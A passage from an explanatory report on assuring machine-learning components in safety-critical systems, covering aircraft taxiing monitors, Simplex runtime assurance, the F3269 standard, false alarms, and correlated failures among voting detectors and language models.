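| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all images combined | 30.7% |

The combined figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis only in the dark. An assessor who saw only the combined figure could not tell how strongly the true figure depends on light.

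Watson and colleagues found a similar difference for a simulated racing car with a laser scanner. The highest probability of an error was 6.9% over four right-hand bends and 33.8% over four left-hand bends, so the car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but not on an anticlockwise one.

Splitting the data helps only if somebody thinks of the condition that matters and has enough images of it. Splitting images into bright and dark, for example, doesn't account for snow on the centreline. A simulator can help to find missing conditions. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used software to search for simulated conditions in which Boeing's system strayed far from the centreline or left the runway, and then used the failures to retrain the network. Such a search can't show that no dangerous conditions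 remain.

### Measuring the position in other ways

The work on contracts for taxiing began with a demonstration that relied on extra sensors. Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked together in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the resulting system, which uses a neural network to estimate the position of the centreline and can overrule the network. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback provide safety during operation.

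The system estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in three other ways:

- The GPS monitor uses velocity from satellite navigation and is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor calculates movement from measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate. It is the last resort.

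A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, so that the system can return to normal after an intervention.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The manager bases its command on where the aircraft would come to rest, and slowing down lets the aircraft drift further before it must brake. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, drifts 1 metre sideways for every 10 metres forward and brakes at 2 m/s². At 10 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 2.5 metres as it does, so it must start braking by 5.5 metres from the centreline. At 5 metres per second, it drifts only about 0.6 metres while stopping and can wait until 7.4 metres. In the extra time, the network may recover or the monitors' confidence may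 rise.

To provoke failures, the team trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can contain a bad network. But Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or the rates of missed interventions and unnecessary stops, so the demonstration doesn't establish how reliable the protection is.

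The team also wrote contracts for the parts and used a tool called AGREE to check that the contracts fit together. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both meet those specifications. These proofs cover the system's logic but cannot show that a sensor is as accurate as its contract states.

### Assumptions that nobody can check in flight

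The two approaches to taxiing rely on different assumptions. The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived needs no information about light or weather, but it assumes that the aircraft starts in the expected position and responds to each command exactly as the model predicts. If the aircraft slides on a wet taxiway, the monitor may record the aircraft as being in the middle lane when it is in the right one. It would then permit a right turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

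Cofer's system measures the position, so it can detect the slide if at least one of its sensors is accurate enough. That assumption can fail over time as sensor errors grow. If the inertial monitor's acceleration reading is wrong by 0.01 m/s², its position error is 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The contract for this monitor should therefore include a time limit, which the system can check with a clock. The system has no similar check for a GPS error that grows slowly while the other two monitors are unavailable.

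Engineers can replace such an assumption with something measurable, add a margin, or make someone responsible for it before the journey, such as airport staff who inspect the painted lines. They can also require the component to report that it doesn't know. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this last option when a component's assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. Such reporting works only if the component can detect the problem.

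Zheng and colleagues treat a contract for a learned component as a record of what engineers expect of it and under which conditions. Such a record is not a formal guarantee by itself. They suggest that contracts could state probabilities or differ between scenarios, as in Watson's work. They also expect large AI models to help draft contracts and find missing assumptions, if people or conventional tools check the drafts. These are proposals for research, and the listed open problems include how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to certify systems that keep changing.

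### Runway alignment and the Overarching Properties

A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies similar reasoning to a more demanding task. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that lines up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, photograph the runway. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and the flight management system and autopilot steer.

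The study organises its safety argument around the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. A product is acceptable if its developers can show that it has all three properties:

- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what people need from it.
- Correctness: the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
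- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For runway alignment, a description that omits snow-covered markings might lack intent. A network that exceeds its permitted error on a dry runway in daylight lacks correctness. A network that also reacts to a taxiway line leading off the runway might lack innocuity.

Contracts relate most directly to correctness, because they state what each part must do and under which conditions. Innocuity is harder to show for a neural network, because reviewers cannot trace its behaviour to requirements and so cannot identify behaviour that no requirement calls for. The argument therefore has to show that unexpected outputs can have only a limited effect on the aircraft.

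Paul and colleagues analyse failures at three levels, which are the alignment system, the perception subsystem and the neural network inside it. They then write system requirements and refine them. They also set a requirement for the flight management system, which receives the position estimates, so a black-box component can add requirements to the systems connected to it. For instance, if engineers cannot guarantee that the network's position estimate will never jump by 5 metres between two images, they could require the receiving system to reject jumps that the aircraft could not physically make.

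The researchers' previous example was a system at development assurance level D, where a failure has only minor consequences. For runway alignment they assumed level A, the strictest, to test the argument harder. They considered one version in which a person can override the autopilot and another with no human involvement. A contract for the first could assume that a pilot will correct a persistent error, if there is evidence that pilots can do so in time. In the second, the equipment would have to guarantee that correction.

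Paul and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising but needs more work before it is robust and practical. It currently covers only neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The FAA has not adopted the report as policy, and no aircraft uses the system it describes.

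## Limits, monitors and fallbacks

A contract records what the AI component assumes and guarantees, but some part of the system has to act when an assumption fails. Engineers have four main ways to contain a wrong output during operation. The table applies them to an AI component that moves a robot arm beside a wall.

| Means | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on outputs | The motor drive cuts every speed command to 0.5 m/s | Any command outside the range | Harmful commands inside the range, such as 0.5 m/s straight at the wall |
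| Check on inputs | A light meter detects that the bench is darker than the operating domain allows | Conditions the component was not developed for, perhaps before it makes a mistake | Mistakes in ordinary conditions |
| Check on the state of the whole system | A monitor compares the arm's speed with its distance from the wall | A dangerous approach, whether the AI, the motor or a person caused it | Hazards that it doesn't measure, or that develop faster than it can respond |
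| Physical barrier | A steel stop in front of the wall | Movement past the stop, even if all the software has failed | Harm on the near side, such as a dropped flask |

These measures work best together. With a speed limit, engineers know how quickly the monitor must react and how much energy the steel stop must absorb. A 20 kg arm hits the stop with 2.5 joules of energy at 0.5 m/s, but with 40 joules at 2 m/s. If safety requires the arm to do something, such as put down a hot flask, the system also needs a fallback that can do it.

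An input check can use a separate sensor to measure a condition such as poor light, as Fenn and colleagues describe, but this helps only if engineers know which conditions make the AI perform badly. Alternatively, the check can compare each input with the training data, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does, and may then react to conditions that engineers did not anticipate.

Some changes don't show up in the inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. If a workshop starts keeping glass flasks in the blue boxes that used to hold plastic ones, the camera images look the same, but the arm now grips the flasks too hard. Many monitors track data drift as a substitute for accuracy because the right answer is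 often unavailable during operation.

### The Simplex architecture

When a monitor rejects the AI's command, the system needs a replacement. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can. Lui Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to 1998.

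*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items without adding, changing or deleting any, and then checks that they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts them instead, so the user always gets a correct result and usually gets it quickly. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, whereas bubble sort can take about 500 billion.

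Control commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell during operation whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system would remain recoverable after the command. One cycle has four steps:

1. The high-performance controller, here the AI component, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the system if it carried out that command for one time step.
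3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from the predicted state, the switch passes the AI's command to the machine.
4. Otherwise, the switch passes on the fallback's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule as a formula. In words:

command sent = AI's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; fallback's command, otherwise

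The rule doesn't depend on how the AI works or how often it fails, so it applies equally to an untrained network. Sha lists three properties that engineers must still verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the fallback or the switching software, the fallback must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. Partitioning provides much of the first two.

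Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within flight conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### Where the fallback can still recover

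*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this range more exactly. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the fallback can always keep the system in R.

A state can be admissible but not recoverable. Suppose the robot arm is 5 cm from the wall, moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The arm has not hit anything, but it needs 6.25 cm to stop. Even if the fallback takes over now and brakes perfectly, the arm hits the wall at about 0.22 m/s. The system therefore has to switch to the fallback while it is still inside R.

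It also has to happen early enough to allow for delay. Suppose 50 milliseconds pass between the moment the arm reaches a given position and the moment the brakes act. This includes the time to read the sensor, make the decision and engage the brakes. By the braking formula from the pedestrian example, the distance the arm needs is:

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.0875 metres

The monitor must therefore trigger the stop at least 8.75 cm before the wall. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 2 cm, the monitor has to add those 2 cm to the margin.

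These margins reduce the arm's working space. The table applies to an arm whose tip moves inside a cube with 60 cm sides, with the same margin at all six faces.

| Delay | Sensor error | Margin | Share of the cube where the tip can move at full speed in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | none | 8.75 cm | 36% |
| 50 ms | 2 cm | 10.75 cm | 26% |
| 150 ms | none | 13.75 cm | 16% |
| 150 ms | 2 cm | 15.75 cm | 11% |

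A less crude monitor would vary the margin with speed. At 0.2 m/s the arm needs only 2 cm, so by moving slowly it could work close to the wall. But the AI might be speeding the arm up when the monitor intervenes. If the arm accelerates at 2 m/s² during the 50 ms delay, it reaches 0.3 m/s and needs 3.5 cm in total. Engineers have to use the larger figure unless something else limits the acceleration.

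For most machines, R is much harder to calculate. One method approximates it with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits inside the true set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that checking whether the machine's state is inside the ellipsoid takes little computation but is conservative for complicated dynamics, so the fallback takes over in many states where the AI could safely have continued.

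Another method repeatedly calculates, while the system is running, every state it could reach in the near future. The vehicle monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to a collision-avoiding controller if the car's reachable states overlap with an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable states. This monitor can adapt to the situation, but it needs more computing power and must finish its calculations in time.

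A fallback that keeps the system safe may still take a long time to bring it back to normal. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) notes that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not account for a deadline for this correction.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two Simplex systems they built around neural networks. In each, the network shares a chip with the monitor and the fallback, but a hypervisor (a small program that manages the hardware) keeps the network in a separate partition from both. Only the trusted partition can command the motors.

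The first system balances a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. A neural network with 769 parameters normally controls the motor, and a conventional linear controller is the fallback. The monitor calculates an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

Here, x contains the angles of the arm and the pendulum and their rates of change. P is a matrix of weights, chosen so that the region where the index is below 1 is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable set. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network resumes control when the index falls below 0.1. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the index and whether the network is delivering commands on time.

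In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back near its balance point, and the network then resumed control. Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. However, the full exchange with the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, which left less than 1% of the 4-millisecond control period to spare.

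Nesti and colleagues also ran simulations starting from the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. They found no state from which the fallback failed, but acknowledged that sampling cannot rule one out. They left out the prediction step of the switching rule, so a single bad command could in theory carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state. They accepted this risk because the ellipsoid is conservative and they never saw it happen.

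The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Its monitor uses a LiDAR, a laser sensor, to measure the distance to the nearest obstacles, and defines three zones by that distance. The monitor limits the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

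The researchers tested this design in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed it in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle of 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attacker who doubles the network's speed commands, from at most 1 m/s to at most 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the zones limited its speed and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

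Nesti and colleagues had made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a narrow corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network's last layer limited its output to 1 m/s. In the third test, the simulated attack removed that limit and with it part of the justification for the small zones, even though the rover hit nothing. A safety argument should rely on an output limit only if the limit is in the trusted partition.

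Nesti and colleagues show individual runs and give no rates for missed or unnecessary interventions. Estimating those rates would take many more tests. Even 50 successful stops in front of a thrown box, without a failure, would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor fails in at most about 6% of such cases.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns these ideas into requirements. ASTM is a standards organisation. It wrote the document mainly for unmanned aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any function that developers have not assured by the usual aviation methods. Around this function, the designer places four kinds of trusted component:

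- The input manager checks data before the other trusted components use it, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- The switch connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time.
- One or more recovery functions act as fallbacks.

Designers have to define two boundaries. Runtime assurance has failed if the system crosses the outer one, the "predefined bounds". A recovery function takes over at the inner one, the trigger threshold. For the robot arm, the outer boundary is the wall and the inner one is 8.75 cm in front of it.

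They also have to determine where the protection works:

coverage = conditions that at least one monitor covers ∩ conditions that at least one recovery function covers

The symbol ∩ means that both must apply. Suppose a drone's monitor works at heights above 20 metres, and the drone's only recovery function works up to 120 metres in winds below 10 m/s. The standard then allows the drone to rely on this protection only between 20 and 120 metres in winds below 10 m/s, so take-off and landing need some other protection.

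F3269 separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures of the trusted components themselves. It only recommends that they keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent frequent switching, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. An aircraft could therefore comply with the standard and still interrupt its AI too often to be useful.

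The trusted components must be as dependable as the function requires. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the function needs assurance level A, the components that bound it need level A too. Fenn and colleagues add that, under current processes, the monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the AI under all operating conditions. They consider it unclear whether anyone can achieve that.

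The standard's main example is an automatic ground collision avoidance system already in use on US Air Force F-16s. It takes control when a crash into terrain is imminent and returns control when the flight path is clear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The complex function in this case is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system is good evidence that a monitor can protect against a controller nobody can verify, but its task suits this approach unusually well because terrain doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

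ASTM also expects runtime assurance to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would help with AI components, which developers retrain often. But a retrained model may cross the trigger threshold more often than the old one, so designers would still need to check how often the fallback takes over.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that makes many decisions can be impractical even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an input monitor checks 10 images a second for 8 hours a day, or 288,000 images a day. If it wrongly rejects 1 image in 1,000 and stops the arm each time, it causes up to 288 unnecessary stops a day. Reducing this to about three a day requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

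Most alarms may still be false. If the arm meets an unfamiliar situation once in 20 working days, and the monitor detects 95% of such situations, there are about 60 false alarms for every real one. Staff may stop taking the alarms seriously, or ask engineers to make the monitor less sensitive, which would reduce its detection rate. An unnecessary stop can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

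SMIRK and TaxiNet give some idea of how well input monitors work. SMIRK's anomaly detector wrongly rejected nearly 2,800 correct detections, and its perfect score on boxes and pyramids is weak evidence of how it would respond to a deer.

Păsăreanu and colleagues reported that their check on TaxiNet rejected 17.9% of images and raised the share of correct headings from 70% to 76%. From these figures, the check caught roughly a third of the wrong headings (10 of every 30) and rejected about 1 in 9 of the correct ones. This measures how well the check detected errors rather than unfamiliar images, but errors are what endanger the aircraft. At those rates, the check could be one layer of protection among several but not the main one.

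As in the pedestrian example, waiting for several suspicious images in a row reduces false alarms but adds delay. At 10 images a second, waiting for three instead of one increases the margin the robot arm needs by 10 cm, to 18.75 cm.

### Repeated switching and untested transitions

A system with one threshold can switch rapidly between the AI and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the AI is moving the arm toward an object 5 cm from the wall. The monitor stops the arm at 8.75 cm, the fallback moves it back slightly, the AI regains control and moves it forward, and the cycle repeats. This wears out the equipment and can be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable on their own may be unstable when the system alternates between them.

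The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the threshold for taking control away and the one for giving it back, such as the pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the fallback has to reduce the pendulum's deviation to about 32% of its value at the boundary before the network can resume. A wider gap means fewer switches but more time under the less capable controller.

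The system can also modify the AI's command without replacing the controller. Zheng and colleagues call this shielding, and suggest using it for small violations and switching controllers for serious ones. For the robot arm, a shield could reduce speed gradually as the arm approaches the wall. Shielding does not solve the problem completely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a problem of safety filters, which adjust commands in this way, and describes designs that blend two controllers as difficult to certify.

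Switching to or from a fallback needs its own tests. Suppose a drone's fallback holds the last height it stored, which is from ten minutes ago, when the drone was 30 metres lower. The fallback passes every test when tested alone, but when it takes over, the drone drops 30 metres. F3269 requires the monitor to support switches from the complex function to a fallback, between fallbacks, and back to the complex function. With three fallbacks, that makes 12 transitions (3 + 6 + 3), and each can start from many states.

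Normal operation provides little evidence about these transitions if they are rare. A fallback that takes over once in 1,000 hours may have run only a few times before it is needed in an emergency, so testers have to provoke failures, as Cofer's team did with badly trained taxiing networks. Showing that a transition fails at most once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Those trials must start from states that represent the ones in which the AI is likely to fail.

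### When the monitor has to find the obstacle

The robot arm's monitor can be simple because the wall doesn't move. It needs only the arm's position and speed, which conventional sensors in the joints can measure. If the obstacle is a technician's hand, the monitor also has to locate the hand, which may be the task the designers introduced AI to do.

Fenn and colleagues identify this circularity in a related design that replaces uncertain AI estimates with safe values and adjusts its tolerance for uncertainty to the situation. To determine the situation, the system generally needs the dependable perception that it lacks. They also point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are learned. Such a monitor would need the same kind of evidence as the AI component, usually to a higher standard.

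Even perfect perception would not reveal what the technician will do next. Zheng and colleagues note that monitors cannot check every property during operation, because some depend on future behaviour or on quantities that no sensor measures. Designers can instead plan for the worst case. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 60 cm in that time. The monitor would therefore have to trigger the stop when the hand is about 69 cm away, compared with 8.75 cm for the wall. If the hand were at the centre of the 60 cm cube, the arm could not move at full speed anywhere inside it.

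Another option is to give the monitor a simpler task than the AI's. The rover's monitor checks only the distance to the nearest surface and doesn't identify objects. Nesti and colleagues chose LiDAR because it measures distance directly, whereas camera images depend on light and need more interpretation. But the rover's network steers by the same LiDAR distances. If the laser passes through a glass door, the network will drive the rover towards the door and the monitor will not stop it.

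## Independence between the AI and its protections

The rover's network and its monitor use the same laser, so one glass door can make both fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more parts that engineers counted as separate protections. Designers who add a second layer of protection often multiply the failure probabilities of the two layers, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

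Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. In that case:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two layers each fail on 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If the second layer instead fails on half of the demands on which the first fails, both fail on 1 demand in 200.

Engineers try to achieve independence in several ways, none of which guarantees it:

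- Redundancy means that more than one part can do the job. Two identical cameras are redundant, but fog blinds both.
- Diversity means that the parts do the job differently, as a camera and a radar do. Fog affects radar much less, but both channels can still fail if their designers worked from the same mistaken requirement.
- Physical separation keeps a fire, flood or power fault from reaching both parts. Two computers in different rooms still give the same wrong answer if they run the same model on the same image.

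Redundancy works well against wear because two identical pumps rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that it does not necessarily work as well for software, where the benefit depends on how independent the failures caused by design faults are.

### What an AI component can share with its monitor

If the monitor is also a trained model, the two can share much more than hardware:

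| Shared cause | How it could make both miss a person |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Low sun dazzles the camera that both use |
| Training data | Neither data set contains anyone lying on the ground |
| Labels | The same labelling tool marked people on scooters as vehicles |
| Pretrained model | Developers adapted both from one general vision model with the same blind spot |
| Supplier | One company reused its faulty image-processing code in both |
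| Crafted input | A printed pattern on a jacket fools both |

Developers may share some sources of error without knowing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that training takes so much data that developers often let another AI system label it. Two companies that use the same labelling system could inherit the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite research on "universal" crafted inputs that can disrupt any image classifier, so an attacker may not need to know which models a system contains.

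Buying the monitor from a different supplier is only weak evidence of independence, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Suppliers train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring how strongly the monitor's failures correlate with the AI's and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

### Voting among four systems

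The nuclear sandbox group suggested voting as one way to make an AI system more robust, and ONR and the Environment Agency give "2 out of 4" as an example. Suppose four detectors look for people near a robot, and the robot stops if at least two of them report someone. Each detector misses 1 person in 100. If the misses are independent, the group misses a person only when three or four detectors do:

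4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 in a million. The number of detectors that must agree is a compromise between misses and false alarms. The table assumes that each detector also reports a person on 1 in 100 occasions when nobody is there, again independently of the others.

| Detectors that must agree | Missed people | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
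| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 4 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |

To allow for shared causes, engineers use the beta factor (β), the fraction of one channel's failures that come from a cause that disables all the channels at once. With p as the probability that one channel fails, the group's failure probability is approximately:

βp + 4 × ((1 − β)p)³

If β is 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. That is over a hundred times the figure for independent detectors, and nearly all of the group's misses now come from the shared cause.

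Adding more detectors does not reduce the shared part. Making each detector ten times better reduces the shared part only tenfold, but the independent part a thousandfold. β would have to be 0.04% for the shared part to be as small as 4 in a million.

For conventional equipment, engineers estimate β from operating experience and from checklists covering factors such as separation and diversity. AI components have little operating experience. The formula is also a simplification, because a single cause might disable only three of the four detectors, which would still defeat this vote.

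### Programs that people wrote independently

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before modern AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined whether programs written this way fail independently.

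*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial, in which all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

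The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes them as limiting this conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) called the programs individually "extremely reliable".

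Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's result. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the question debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

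Programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 200. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 40,000, but they actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 400. Diversity helps most when different inputs are hard for different programs, which could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

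Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

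Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. But at the 95th percentile the count barely changed, from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group make.

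### How often trained models make the same mistake

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports the measurements closest to a safety function. Nagao and Machida ran object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, and five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4%. If each of the five had been wrong 19.4% of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been wrong on about 0.03%.

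Their results for pairs of detectors allow a rough estimate of β. For two channels, the joint error rate is βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Pair | Average error rate of each | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | β that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | about 25% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% | about 76% |

FCOS and SSD had the fewest shared errors of all 21 pairs, yet their β is five times the 5% in the voting example. These are ordinary detectors tested in one simulated town, and they were not designed to protect each other, so a careful design might do better.

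Nagao and Machida also gave one detector images from five cameras mounted up to 60 cm from the centre of the car. The detector was wrong on all five views for 9.7% of objects, so different models helped more than different viewpoints. A vote among four models scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, slightly above the best single model's 0.588. Adding a fifth, weaker model lowered the score to 0.559.

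Language models show the same pattern. They are a long way from a robot's protective stop, but researchers have compared many of them on the same questions:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
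- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base model, and also between more accurate models. Engineers who pick the most accurate models may therefore get the least diversity.

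Some of this agreement occurs because certain questions mislead almost any model. To separate out that effect, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question match. The distinction helps researchers explain the errors, but a safety case has to count every joint failure, whatever its cause.

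*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes voting among diverse models and relies on the claim that the models make independent errors. The measurements do not support that claim, but voting could still provide a smaller benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a way to express that benefit as a share of the gain expected if errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports one study of AI-written code in which combining models delivered less than half of that expected gain.

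### How much credit to give diversity

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two diverse systems. If each fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both would fail together on 1 demand in 100 million. To confirm that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure, as many as for a single system with the same target.

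They still see a use for diversity in a "ladder" of protection like a nuclear plant's. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the safety assurance. The limitation system reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive. A self-driving car could similarly have a main AI system, a diverse AI system that concentrates on safety, and conventional emergency braking.

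The detectors FCOS and SSD shared about 36% of their errors. If the main AI made 100 dangerous errors a year, a second detector with that overlap, used as the middle layer, might leave about 36 for the emergency brake. The car would brake abruptly less often, but the emergency brake would still have to be nearly as reliable as before.

The AI systems also need separate perception for this to work. If both use the same internal map of the surroundings and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither can react. But if each has its own map, the maps will sometimes disagree, and the car may then brake unnecessarily. The sandbox group listed conventional systems as a possible source of diversity, and these avoid shared training data and labels.

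### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

The usual rule is that a monitor takes nothing from the AI it watches. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) challenges this rule because a monitor with little information has to be very cautious.

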